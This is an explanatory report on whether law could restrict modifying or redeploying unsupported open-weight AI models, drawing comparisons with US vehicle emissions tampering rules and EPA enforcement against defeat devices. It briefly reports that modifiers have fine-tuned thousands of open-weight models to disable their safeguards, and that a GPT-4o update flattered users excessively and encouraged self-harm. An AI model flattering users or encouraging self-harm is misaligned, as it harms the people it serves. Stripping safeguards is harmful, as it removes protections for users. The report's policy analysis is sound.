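# Restricting which AI models may legally be modified or redeployed by third parties

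## What would a limit on modifying AI models restrict?

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and other people then train those models further, connect them to other software and put the results back into use. A version limit is a rule that would permit this only for versions the original developer still supports. Vehicle law similarly restricts what owners and workshops may change on a car after its sale.

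### Open-weight and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, regardless of the licence's terms on use. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which were released in August 2025. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and customers use it over the internet.

In practice, hosted and downloadable models differ in how much the developer can still do after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit it, revoke access, discontinue the model, or update its safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters meant to prevent harmful use. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone else has downloaded.

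*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from a single website.

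A developer can publish a model's weights without publishing the rest of the system. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into components, including training data, source code and weights, and argues that each can be open to a different degree. Someone who has only the weights can use the model and keep training it. But *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper that favours fully open models, notes that they cannot rebuild it with a different data mix or architecture if the developer has withheld the training recipe. People who hold an old version can therefore often patch it, but they can rarely rebuild it in this way.

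### What a modifier can do, and who modifiers are

The most common change is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, usually a much smaller set than the original. A modifier can also merge a model with others, or compress it by storing each weight less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Some modifiers build a program around the model that lets it search the web or carry out tasks as an agent. Modifiers can also disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that anyone who has the model can trivially switch off filters that sit outside it, and that modifiers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Any such change produces a derivative, a model made by altering another model, and the modifier can publish it in turn.

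These modifications cost little compared with the original training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training cost. Most of the techniques in that research raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that someone else built, including people who only write software around the model without changing its weights. A legislature would have to decide whether to use such a broad definition, which could cover a company that connects an unaltered model to its customer database. Downstream developers range from individuals and academics to start-ups and multinational corporations. Most adapt a model to a field such as medicine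 or finance, some try to improve it generally, and others look for safety flaws and repair them. A few want to cause harm. The number of downstream developers is large in any case, since Hugging Face, the best-known website for downloading weights, reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones.

A firm that offers another developer's old model to customers unchanged falls outside that definition because it has modified nothing. A version limit would still cover the firm, because it has redeployed the model.

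### One model from developer to product

Gemma, for example, is a family of open-weight models that Google introduced in February 2024. Before a new Gemma model is released, only Google holds the weights, and it can change or cancel the model.

Google then publishes the weights on a hosting platform, a website from which anyone can download them. The platform now also holds a copy, and it decides what to show about the model's origin, which security checks to run on the files and who gets access, according to *Responsibility follows control* (2026) by the software developer Dries Buytaert. Either Google or the platform can take the page down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such removals as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but they do not affect copies that people already have. For example, Microsoft deleted its model WizardLM 2 in 2024 after realising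 that it had skipped a test for toxic output, but others had already downloaded the model and shared it again, as Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*.

Suppose a small company downloads Gemma and fine-tunes it to draft hospital discharge letters. The company holds both the original and the derivative. Google cannot alter either, but Google still has a contract with the company. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which cover every Gemma model except Gemma 4, require the company to mark the files it has changed and pass on the restrictions on use. If the company breaches the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the company must then delete every copy, including derivatives. This works only if Google discovers the breach and the company complies. The terms do not let Google end the agreement because a version is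 old.

A software firm then builds the derivative into a product for hospitals. It may take its own copy of the weights or pay the fine-tuning company to run the model. In the second case, only the fine-tuning company can change or withdraw the model. The software firm decides which patient records the system can read and whether a doctor must approve each letter. The hospital holds the weights only if it installs the product on its own machines.

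If Google finds a flaw in the original, it can publish a corrected version. The correction reaches the hospital only after the company repeats its fine-tuning on the new version and the software firm replaces the old model. Google cannot make either of them do this and may not know they exist. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect what happens downstream, let alone remedy it.

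### What "supported" could mean

Under the rule, a supported version is one the developer still fixes and answers flaw reports about. A legacy model is a version that people still use after that support has ended. These ideas have a familiar meaning in ordinary software. Buytaert describes how Drupal, the open-source system for building websites that he founded, handles a security report. A team keeps the problem private, prepares a fix, then tells site owners in a published notice to upgrade.

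"Supported" has no settled meaning for open-weight models. Google supplies Gemma "as is", under terms that allow it to update the models from time to time but don't require it to. Whether a model qualifies as supported could depend on whether a legislature defines the term as the newest release, any version the developer still lists on its website, or a version the developer has promised to maintain until a stated date.

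The word "fix" is also ambiguous, because repairing a flaw in the weights produces a different set of weights. Whether the result is a repaired old version or a new one depends largely on what the developer calls it. A developer may also stop releasing new versions altogether. *Project Greenhouse* warns that nothing guarantees further releases under the same licence, and that organisations that rely on them may reach a dead end. Under a strict version limit, no one could then lawfully modify any model in that family.

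When a provider retires a hosted model, every customer loses access at once. Customers who fine-tuned the model through the provider's service can lose their derivatives too, because these run on the provider's computers. A downloaded model, however, keeps working as before after support for it ends. A version limit would therefore add little for hosted models, which the provider can already withdraw, and nearly all of its effect would be on open-weight models.

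### The version limit and its parts

In full, the rule would be roughly that no one but the developer may modify a version of a model, or deploy or distribute that version or a derivative of it, unless the developer supports the version at the time. This combines several prohibitions, and a legislature could enact one without the others.

- **Altering old versions.** Fine-tuning, merging or compressing an unsupported version would be unlawful, even if the result never left the modifier's own computer.
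- **Republishing them.** No one could upload the weights of an unsupported version, altered or not. People who already had a copy could keep it and change it.
- **Offering them as a service.** A company could not run an unsupported version for paying customers, although those customers never receive the weights. Google's terms for Gemma count this as distribution. A statute could just as well treat it separately, since a company that runs a service can still switch it off and someone who has passed on a file cannot.
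- **Running them privately.** The hospital in the example would have to stop using its installed copy on the day support ended, although it had altered nothing and shared nothing.

The last of these goes furthest, and its general wording leaves unclear what it covers. The statute would have to specify whether a hospital that runs a model only for its own staff has "put it into service".

The parts of a limit would also remove different freedoms. The Open Source Initiative defines open-source AI as a system that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose (quoted in Foster, 2025, *Openness in AI and downstream governance*). A ban on altering old versions removes the freedom to modify them, and a ban on running them privately removes even the freedom to use them. Many developers have already granted these freedoms permanently. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded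 models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found 61.4% under permissive open-source licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT. For such models, a version limit would override by law a permission that the developer can no longer withdraw by contract.

The company in the example may have made its discharge-letter model while Google still supported the original. If Google then ends support, the company has broken no rule by making the derivative, but the wording above would forbid further sales. The company might fix flaws and answer reports itself, and the rule would have to specify whether that counts as support. It is also unclear which models are derivatives. Google's definition includes a model trained on Gemma's output to imitate it, and such a model may contain none of Gemma's weights. A merged model can have one supported parent and one unsupported parent.

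### Other tests, and the nearest proposals

A rule could instead depend on whether the modifier removed a safeguard, one of the criteria Williams and colleagues suggest for deciding which modifiers should face obligations. It could depend on how capable the model is. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants safety testing for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. Or it could depend on what people use the model for. *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence of the image generator Stable Diffusion, forbids uses including harassment and medical advice.

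In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government keep the option of restricting certain future classes of model weights if their risks outweigh their benefits. Under the EU's AI Act, a modifier's duties depend on whether the modification passes a threshold, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

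A brief search found no bill that would confine modification or redeployment to supported versions, and no author who argues for such a statute. The nearest proposal concerns contracts. Gagnon and colleagues, who are mostly lawyers, want developers to be able to reserve a right in their licences to make every user move to a newer version, accept new restrictions, or stop using the model. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and allow time for the change, which is 30 days in their example. The developer could use this right only if the model had a demonstrable problem, such as a bias or a weak safeguard, and not just because the version was old.

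Some licences have come closer to a version limit than that. Paragraph 7 of the Stable Diffusion licence of August 2022 says "You shall undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model." This duty covers private use as well as redistribution. It is stricter than a version limit in one respect, because a developer may support several versions but only one can be the latest. It is also much weaker, because it requires only reasonable efforts and is backed only by a contract. The successor licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), dropped the clause three months later.

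Google's first terms for Gemma included a similar duty. On the day of release, the programmer Simon Willison objected in *21st February 2024* that one of the main reasons to run a model yourself is to avoid updates that break carefully tested prompts. Google had removed the duty by the 1 April version of its *Gemma Terms of Use* (2024).

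## How does vehicle law decide which modifications are legal?

In the United States, the law on modifying a vehicle after its sale comes mainly from the federal Clean Air Act, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces. The Act covers the parts and software that limit a vehicle's emissions, so a workshop needs to consider it when changing an exhaust or reprogramming an engine, but not when repainting a truck or fitting a louder stereo.

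### Approval before sale

Under U.S. federal law, a manufacturer may not sell a new vehicle or engine unless EPA has issued it a certificate of conformity. In the application, the manufacturer describes the parts of the design that control emissions. On a modern diesel truck, these include the exhaust filters and catalysts and the engine computer's program, which controls the timing of fuel injection and so affects how much pollution the engine produces. The manufacturer must then build to the approved design, called the certified configuration, and EPA judges most later changes against it.

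A certificate reflects the limits in force for its model year. A 2005 truck has a design that met the 2005 limits, and its owner does not have to rebuild it when EPA tightens the limits for new trucks.

Dealers have little freedom to alter a truck's emission controls, even before it is sold. Under federal regulations (eCFR), EPA may allow manufacturers of heavy vehicles to authorise changes by dealers before delivery, but only from one certified configuration to another, such as a different approved axle ratio. A dealer who goes beyond the manufacturer's instructions may be tampering.

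### The ban on tampering

Tampering means removing or disabling an emission control that the manufacturer installed to meet federal standards. Until the vehicle is delivered to its first buyer, the Act forbids anyone to tamper with it, knowingly or not. After delivery, it forbids only knowing tampering.

When Congress passed the tampering ban in 1970, it applied after sale only to manufacturers and dealers. In 1977 Congress added repair businesses, leasing firms and fleet operators. Private owners who removed the catalytic converters from their own cars broke no federal tampering rule until 1990, when Congress extended the ban to "any person". Vehicle safety law is still narrower. The U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling required safety equipment, but it does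 not mention private owners.

The Clean Air Act allows a mechanic to remove an emission control to repair or replace it, or to reach another part, provided that the control works properly afterwards. The tampering ban does not require the mechanic to use the manufacturer's own parts, and with limited exceptions, manufacturers may not tell buyers that the emissions warranty depends on using them. However, EPA expects repairers to follow the manufacturer's instructions and relies on the manufacturer for the technical details of the certified configuration.

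EPA's main guidance on tampering is the 2020 enforcement policy *EPA Tampering Policy*, by Susan Parker Bodine, then the agency's head of enforcement. At the time, the maximum penalty for each act of tampering was $48,192 for a manufacturer or dealer and $4,819 for an individual (Bodine, 2020). Both amounts rise with inflation.

### Defeat devices, from parts sellers and from Volkswagen

In 1990, Congress added a separate ban on the trade in parts called defeat devices. No one may make, sell, offer or install a part if one of its principal effects is to bypass or disable an emission control and they know or should know that buyers will use it that way. A seller can break this rule before anyone modifies a vehicle, and choosing not to find out how customers use the product is no defence.

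Some defeat devices are hardware, such as a hollow pipe that replaces a filter. Others are software, such as a "tuner" that rewrites the program in the engine's computer. A "delete kit" typically combines a tuner with replacement pipes so that the truck runs normally without its exhaust treatment. In 2020 the maximum penalty was $4,819 per device, and a single product that alters several controls can count as several violations.

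A manufacturer, not a parts seller or an owner, installed the best-known defeat device. In September 2015 EPA accused Volkswagen of programming nearly half a million diesel cars to detect an official emissions test, run their emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Manufacturers must disclose such programs when they apply for certification and show that they are not defeat devices, but Volkswagen concealed the software in the cars it submitted.

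A manufacturer in this position has sold cars that do not match their certificates, while an aftermarket seller, which supplies parts for vehicles already in use, helps owners depart from a design that EPA has properly approved. The parts ban applies to any person, so its wording covers both. But in practice EPA polices manufacturers mainly through certification, and Bodine's tampering policy expressly excludes them.

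### The "reasonable basis" test

Read literally, the ban on tampering could apply to a mechanic who replaces a worn catalyst with a slightly different one that works just as well. EPA addressed this problem in June 1974 in Memorandum 1A. In a later summary, EPA explained that a dealer who used an aftermarket part was not tampering if the dealer had a "reasonable basis" to believe that the part would not adversely affect emissions. The memorandum addressed dealers because, after a sale, the ban then applied only to them and to manufacturers.

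Bodine's policy replaced the memorandum in November 2020 and kept its test, which now applies to anyone. EPA typically takes no action against a person who has a documented reasonable basis to conclude that a change does not and will not adversely affect emissions. The documents normally have to exist by the time of the change, so a workshop generally can't rely on tests it runs after an inspection. The policy gives six examples of a reasonable basis, some of which depend on the vehicle's regulatory useful life, the period in years, miles or hours of operation for which it has to meet the emission standards.

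- The work only maintains, repairs or replaces an emission control, and restores it to the certified configuration. The maker of a replacement part should state in writing that it performs identically, and should have drawings or test results to back this up.
- The emissions warranty on an exhaust-treatment system has run out, and tests show that with a replacement system the vehicle would meet its standards for at least half of the regulatory useful life. The new system also needs a permanent label that identifies it.
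- Someone adds a filter or catalyst to a vehicle that EPA certified without one, and anyone familiar with such systems would reasonably expect emissions to fall.
- Tests on an identically altered vehicle show that it will comply with all the applicable rules for its full useful life.
- EPA has certified the part or the change, for example through its voluntary programme for aftermarket parts.
- California's air regulator has exempted the part or the change.

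The policy's list of examples is not exhaustive, and the policy does not bind EPA, which can still pursue a case that seems to fit one of them. EPA also gives no advance approval under the policy and reviews the documents only when it investigates. The law firm King & Spalding, in *EPA Updates Its Vehicle and Engine Tampering & Aftermarket Defeat Device Enforcement*, warns that this may cause trouble for distributors, many of whom rely on what their suppliers tell them.

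EPA has tried to make the testing route hard to abuse. The tester should generally choose the worst case among all the vehicles the part is meant for. EPA also expects an altered vehicle to perform the same during testing as in normal use, which would rule out software like Volkswagen's.

When someone works on a vehicle, EPA compares the result with the vehicle's fully functioning certified configuration, not with the condition in which it arrived. If a customer brings in a truck whose filter is already missing, the mechanic cannot defend the work by arguing that it made nothing worse. EPA will generally take no action if the mechanic restores the filter or refuses the work.

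The policy does not address vehicles used only for competition, whether built for it or converted from road vehicles by their owners. King & Spalding note that it remains unclear how EPA would treat racing parts that also fit ordinary road cars.

### The exception for on-board diagnostics

A vehicle's on-board diagnostics monitor its emission controls and light the "check engine" lamp when one fails. EPA does not apply the reasonable-basis test to changes that affect this system. It may take action against them "regardless of effect on emissions", so a mechanic who alters the diagnostics cannot rely on tests showing that the exhaust is as clean as before.

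EPA's reason is that the diagnostic system keeps vehicles within their emissions limits as they wear out. Some tuners reprogram the engine and override the diagnostics, so a truck with no filter shows no fault. The owner, the next buyer and the inspector lose their easiest way of finding out that the filter is gone. The exception therefore protects the means of detecting tampering, and EPA does not have to prove that any extra pollution resulted.

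It is also a crime to knowingly tamper with a monitoring device that the Act requires, according to an EPA fact sheet. In January 2026 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop criminal tampering charges, but the civil exception for diagnostics was apparently still in effect in July, as the law firm Arnold & Porter reports in *Freedom to Fix* (2026).

### California's approval of parts

EPA examines a part only if it investigates, but California requires approval from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) before anyone sells, advertises or installs certain parts in the state. The requirement covers modified parts, which differ from the originals, and add-on parts, which replace nothing. It does not cover replacement parts that are functionally identical to the originals.

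To get a part approved, its manufacturer must show, by testing or engineering analysis, that the part will not push a vehicle over its certified emission standards or impair the on-board diagnostics. Workshops and owners do not have to test anything themselves, but they check that the part is approved for the vehicle in question. Arnold & Porter report that a state spokesperson put the average approval time at 90 days, though a presidential memorandum of June 2026 called the process slow and costly.

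California is also stricter with sellers. According to King & Spalding, CARB's 2020 enforcement policy makes sellers liable for a part that someone uses illegally, even if the part was sold only for off-road racing.

A CARB exemption is optional outside California but useful, because EPA accepts it as a reasonable basis. EPA still gives the exemption weight after it lapses, provided that it lapsed "due solely to passage of time".

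### Older vehicles often need less proof

Bodine states that the bans on tampering and defeat devices apply for a vehicle's entire life, even after its regulatory useful life and warranty have ended. Owners still may not remove the emissions controls once the manufacturer's obligations end, but they keep the right to repair or modify the vehicle. In several rules, how much the modifier has to prove depends on the vehicle's age.

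Conversions to another fuel show this most clearly. A company that converts petrol vans to natural gas, for instance, must alter emission controls to do so, and it needs an exemption from the tampering ban. The eCFR's *Exemption of Clean Alternative Fuel Conversions From Tampering Prohibition* sorts vehicles by age at the time of conversion:

| Age of the vehicle | What the converter must do |
|---|---|
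| Converted no later than the calendar year after its model year | Obtain a certificate from EPA for the conversion system |
| Older, but within its regulatory useful life | Test the system against the emission standards, document the results and notify EPA |
| Past its regulatory useful life | Send EPA a technical account showing that the system maintains or improves emission levels |

Anyone converting one of the oldest vehicles can skip the full testing required for a newer one. The eCFR's *Exemption provisions for outside useful life vehicles/engines* still require a scan report showing that the vehicle's diagnostics work fully, and EPA may ask for emission tests. Certificates for newer vehicles expire at the end of the conversion model year, but the exemption from the tampering ban continues for as long as the conditions it was based on stay the same.

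The same leniency appears in the reasonable-basis examples. A replacement exhaust-treatment system for a vehicle beyond its emissions warranty must last half of the useful life, whereas most other altered parts need tests covering all of it. A relaxed standard of proof can become outdated if it is not revised. An even older EPA policy, from 1986, governs replacement catalysts for petrol cars whose emissions warranty has ended. The National Association of Clean Air Agencies (NACAA, 2018) complained that the policy had not kept pace with advances in emission controls or with the longer distances that cars now cover.

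A regulation on "post-useful life vehicle modifications" gives owners of heavy vehicles little extra freedom. It covers changes to the truck's body and equipment, but not engine modifications or recalibrations. Owners may modify a vehicle to reduce emissions if they have a reasonable technical basis for knowing that no other pollutant will increase. After the useful life ends, they may also remove fairings, the panels that cut air resistance, if these no longer serve a purpose. For example, an owner may generally remove the roof fairing if the truck will no longer mainly pull box-shaped trailers. An owner whose truck still mainly pulls them on highways may not remove its fairings, however old the truck is.

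This regulation is still in force, but EPA has amended it. Until 2026 it began by presuming that removing or disabling a control the manufacturer had installed to meet that set of heavy-vehicle rules broke the Act, both during and after the vehicle's useful life. The January 2025 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Post-useful life vehicle modifications* includes this presumption. EPA deleted it in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the February rule that repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. The deletion took effect on 20 April. The examples of allowed and forbidden changes remain, and the statutory ban on tampering has not changed.

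The regulation also forbids anyone to disable a speed limiter "prior to its expiration point". A manufacturer may design the limiter to expire after a chosen mileage, after which the owner can lawfully switch it off. If that mileage is below 1,259,000 miles, the official fuel-consumption calculation gives the truck less benefit from the limiter, so the regulator has already accounted for the expiry.

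### Engine swaps and new trucks with old engines

The model year matters more directly when someone puts a different engine into a vehicle. Under Bodine's policy, the installer has a reasonable basis if the resulting vehicle is in the same product category as the one the engine originally powered, and its emissions-related parts all match a certified configuration from the same model year as the chassis or a newer one.

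An installer who wants to use an older engine can still show by testing that the finished vehicle meets its standards for its full useful life. The model-year condition is a shortcut that avoids this testing. EPA has usually tightened its limits over time, so an engine at least as new as the chassis will normally be at least as clean as the one it replaces. The engine's model year is compared with the vehicle's, not with the current year. In practice, installers have few choices, because an engine from one manufacturer rarely fits another's chassis in a way that matches any certified configuration.

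Vehicle law does set a true age limit for glider kits, which are new truck bodies sold without an engine so that a buyer can install a used one. A truck built this way counts as new, so the eCFR's *Glider kits and glider vehicles* generally requires its engine to meet the pollution standards for the truck's assembly year. Exceptions, each with conditions, cover used engines less than three years old, engines of any age with under 100,000 miles, and engines still within their useful life in both years and miles.

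Rebuilding an engine does not reset its age or mileage. The regulation gives the example of an engine from 2003 that is remanufactured in 2012 and installed in a model year 2020 truck. The engine counts as 17 years old, and its mileage includes the distance it covered before the rebuild.

The limit does not apply if the old engine is clean enough. An engine from an earlier year qualifies if the standards for that year were identical to the current ones, and it may be possible to upgrade an older engine to a newer certified configuration. Some small manufacturers that sold gliders in 2014 can also build up to 300 a year with engines that meet only the standards of the engines' original model year. Under these rules, the owner of a 2003 truck can still repair it and keep its 2003 engine.

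### Inspections and recalls

Many states regularly inspect cars' emission controls, but some cars are exempt. California's smog check exempts petrol cars of model year 1975 or earlier, as well as most cars in their first eight model years, which are unlikely to have developed faults. The federal ban on tampering still applies to any required emission controls on exempt cars.

An open safety recall, meaning a known fault that has not been repaired, can stop a vehicle from changing hands. Federal law bars dealers from delivering a new car with an open recall until the repair is complete. Since 2016, a similar rule has applied to companies that rent from fleets of 35 or more cars. But no federal law stops dealers or private sellers from selling a used car with an open recall.

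Recall rules for rental cars depend on whether a car has a specific defect that has not been repaired. A rental company can rent out a 20-year-old car with no open recall but must hold back a one-year-old car that has one. Federal law does not require manufacturers to provide a free repair if the car was first sold more than 15 years before the recall notice, but owners may still drive, modify and sell these cars.

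### One truck, three modifications

Suppose a trucking company owns a model year 2015 diesel truck that, by 2026, is past both its emissions warranty and its regulatory useful life.

The company first needs a new exhaust filter and buys one from an independent manufacturer. The installation is lawful if the filter restores the certified configuration. If the filter is not identical, the manufacturer can rely on tests showing that the truck would meet its standards for at least half of the useful life. This easier test is available because the truck's warranty has ended.

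Next the company considers a tune that gives the engine more power and raises its emissions of nitrogen oxides. No document could supply a reasonable basis for this. The firm that sells the tune is selling a defeat device, and the workshop that installs it is both installing a defeat device and tampering. An employee of the haulage company who knowingly loads the tune is also tampering. If the tune also disabled the "check engine" lamp, EPA could act without evidence about the exhaust. The same would be true of a truck built last year. A different tune could be acceptable if it left the diagnostics alone and tests showed that the truck would still meet its emissions standards for its full useful life.

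Finally the engine wears out. The company may install one from 2015 or later if the finished truck matches a certified configuration in the same product category. A 2005 engine does not qualify, because federal standards for heavy diesel engines became stricter in 2007. To use one, the installer would have to prove by testing that the truck still met the 2015 standards, which it probably would not without additional controls. The same 2005 engine could lawfully replace a worn-out one of the same design in a 2005 truck.

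Vehicle law therefore restricts modifications mainly by their effect on emissions, measured against the standards for the vehicle's model year. There are two exceptions: the diagnostics rule protects detection regardless of a modification's effect on emissions, and the glider rule limits the age and mileage of used engines in new trucks. No rule described here makes a modification illegal because the manufacturer has stopped supporting the model.

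## Has enforcement against vehicle defeat devices worked?

Between 2020 and 2023, EPA collected penalties from many companies that sold defeat devices, mostly for diesel trucks. Its main count of altered trucks stops at the end of 2019, so it cannot show whether fewer owners removed their emission controls afterwards. In 2026 the federal government stopped bringing criminal tampering cases and pardoned nine people involved in earlier ones, although defeat devices are still illegal.

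### How many trucks owners had altered

EPA has long found it hard to say how common tampering is, because many sellers operate online and ship nationwide, and some keep illegal sales out of their business records. In November 2020, the agency's Air Enforcement Division gave state regulators a partial answer in *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks*. The study covers diesel pickups with a maximum loaded weight of 8,500 to 14,000 pounds that were altered from 2010 through 2019.

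The division used sales records that EPA investigators had obtained from 26 companies. It counted each sale of a "delete tune", the software in a delete kit, as one altered truck. EPA considered this a safe assumption because manufacturers generally lock a tune to one vehicle at a time, and because an owner can almost never remove the emissions hardware without a tune.

EPA knew of 57 product lines. For 18 of them it had the manufacturer's own sales figures. For another 27 it had only distributors' figures, which it scaled up by assuming they covered 25%, 50% or 75% of all sales. If distributors reported 1,000 sales of a tune and EPA assumed they covered 50%, the study counted 2,000 trucks. It left out the remaining 12 lines, for which it had no data.

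The reported sales covered 352,109 trucks, and scaling up gave an estimate of 557,478, or about 15% of the pickups in this weight class originally certified with emission controls.

The division estimated the extra pollution by multiplying the difference in emissions between altered and unaltered trucks by the miles each altered truck would probably still cover. In tests, trucks with all their emissions controls removed or disabled emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxides as before, depending on how the testers drove them. For models it had not tested, EPA used more cautious figures from the certification of older engines. It estimated that the altered trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 5,000 tons of soot and other particles over their remaining lives. EPA compared the effect to adding more than 9 million unaltered pickups to the road.

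About half of the trucks were at most three years old when someone altered them, and over 85% were at most eight. A rule that protected emission controls only on old vehicles would not have covered most of this tampering.

### Limits of the estimate

EPA did not present the figure as a national estimate of tampering. The study counted only "full deletes", in which someone removes or disables all the emissions hardware. It excluded tunes that leave the filters and catalysts in place, which can still triple a truck's nitrogen oxide emissions. It also left out cars, large commercial trucks and farm machines, although EPA believed people tampered with most or all types of vehicle.

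Other choices could have made the count too high. About 37% of the trucks counted came from scaling up, and EPA chose the percentages according to how many other distributors offered each product. The count would also include any truck whose owner bought a tune but never used it, or later put the controls back. The pollution figure is a forecast that assumes the trucks stay altered for the rest of their working lives.

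The share of diesel pickups that had been altered varied widely between states. In North Dakota, it was about 26% for pickups from model year 2003 or later. In *Takeaways from America's Diesel Pickup Pollution Disaster*, Komanoff (2020) used EPA's state data to compare California, which had 27 altered pickups per 1,000, to the other 49 states, which had 158 per 1,000. Komanoff credits California's environmental policy for its lower rate.

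California's requirement that certain parts be approved before sale may well have contributed to the gap, but EPA did not study why the rates differed. It also assigned trucks to states using the customer addresses on invoices from 18 cases, so a truck could have been altered in one state and driven in another. The gap is large enough to suggest a real difference, but inspections, penalties or the kind of people who buy diesel pickups in California could explain some or all of it.

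### The 2020–2023 initiative

EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. It concentrated on companies that made or sold the devices, businesses that tampered with whole fleets, and workshops that routinely removed emission controls. It seldom needed to look for individual owners, because one manufacturer could supply thousands of them and its sales records could document thousands of violations.

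EPA left much of the work of reducing demand to the states, many of which have their own laws against driving or selling a tampered vehicle. Inspectors from 26 states and the District of Columbia attended EPA's training.

According to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, the agency completed 172 civil cases over the four years, with penalties of $55.5 million. It also completed 17 criminal cases, which led to $5.6 million in penalties, $1.2 million in restitution and a total of 54 months in prison. In a 2023 civil case, the exhaust companies Flo~Pro and Thunder Diesel agreed to stop selling defeat devices and pay $1.6 million. The same year, the Californian manufacturer Sinister Diesel agreed to pay $1 million after pleading guilty to criminal charges.

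In a January 2023 report, EPA's inspector general, who audits the agency, concluded that EPA was not on track to reach the initiative's goals, called several of its measures vague, and recommended targets linked to known rates of compliance. EPA's acting head of enforcement objected in *Response to the Office of Inspector General Report* (Starfield, 2023) that the report had ignored the initiative's accomplishments and "the deterrence achieved". The response cited more than 130 cases covering over 539,000 violations in three years, and the first preliminary injunction that a court had ordered against a manufacturer and retailer of defeat devices.

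EPA agreed to compare how much pollution its cases prevented each year. The comparison would show how much the agency was doing, but not what proportion of trucks still had working controls.

When the initiative ended, EPA left defeat devices off its priorities for 2024 to 2027 and returned them to its ordinary enforcement work, according to SEMA News' *Aftermarket Defeat Devices Removed From EPA's Top Enforcement Priorities List*. The Specialty Equipment Market Association (SEMA), which represents makers and sellers of aftermarket parts, took the decision as recognition of the industry's progress.

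### Cases compared with trucks

The 189 civil and criminal cases amount to about one for every 2,900 trucks in EPA's estimate. An owner looking only at this ratio could reasonably conclude that the risk of a federal case was tiny.

The ratio is much less informative about sellers. EPA had identified only 32 manufacturers of delete tunes for these pickups, although far more companies sold or installed them. A single case could cover thousands of sales, and Starfield's figures average roughly 4,100 violations per case. A small number of cases could therefore have removed a large part of the supply.

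The average penalty in the same figures was only about $90 per violation, when the legal maximum for a defeat device was close to $5,000. Whether $90 would deter a seller depends on the profit from each device and on what else the settlement required. An order to stop selling could cost a company much more than the penalty, but its customers might then buy from a competitor that EPA had not yet acted against.

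None of these comparisons can show that enforcement deterred tampering, because the trucks in the study were altered before 2020 and the cases ended between 2020 and 2023. A better test would use the same method to count delete tunes sold after 2020. Even a lower count could be misleading, since sellers who expected an investigation would have had more reason to hide their records.

### The case against eBay

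In September 2023 the Justice Department sued eBay on EPA's behalf, alleging that the company had sold defeat devices, offered them for sale and caused their sale. The lawsuit also covered pesticides and other products. If the government had won, it could have acted against one marketplace instead of pursuing each seller who used it.

Orelia Merchant, a federal judge in Brooklyn, dismissed the case on 30 September 2024. Reuters' *EBay wins dismissal of US lawsuit over sale of harmful products* (2024) reported that she relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. She did not consider the administrative and technical support eBay had given sellers a material contribution to their listings.

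*EPA Appeals Dismissal of Suit Against eBay*, by the law firm Sidley, describes two other grounds for the ruling. The judge held that eBay was not the seller of goods that other people listed, and that its part in their transactions did not support the claim that it had caused the sales. Neither finding depends on Section 230, so the government would have had difficulties even without the immunity.

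The government appealed, then asked for more time because the new acting solicitor general had not decided whether to authorise the appeal. According to *DOJ Moves for Voluntary Dismissal of Its Appeal* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025), the government moved to drop the appeal on 24 April 2025. The appeals court therefore never decided whether Judge Merchant was right.

The government did continue a related appeal against EZ Lynk, which sold a device that let drivers reprogram their vehicles with other companies' software, including software that disabled emission controls. A district court had accepted that the system was a defeat device but dismissed the case because it considered EZ Lynk a platform protected by Section 230. The government replied that EZ Lynk manufactured and sold the system, as Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025) explains.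 In August 2025 the appeals court set aside the dismissal, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). A company that makes a device thus has a weaker claim to immunity than a marketplace that lists it, and this distinction could also matter for websites that host modified AI models.

### The end of criminal tampering cases

On 21 January 2026 the Justice Department announced it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Clean Air Act over tampering with on-board diagnostics. In an internal memo, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to drop pending cases as well. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reported that the order could affect more than a dozen prosecutions and over 20 investigations. EPA's head of enforcement, Jeffrey Hall, told staff to stop criminal investigations into tampering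 with emissions software.

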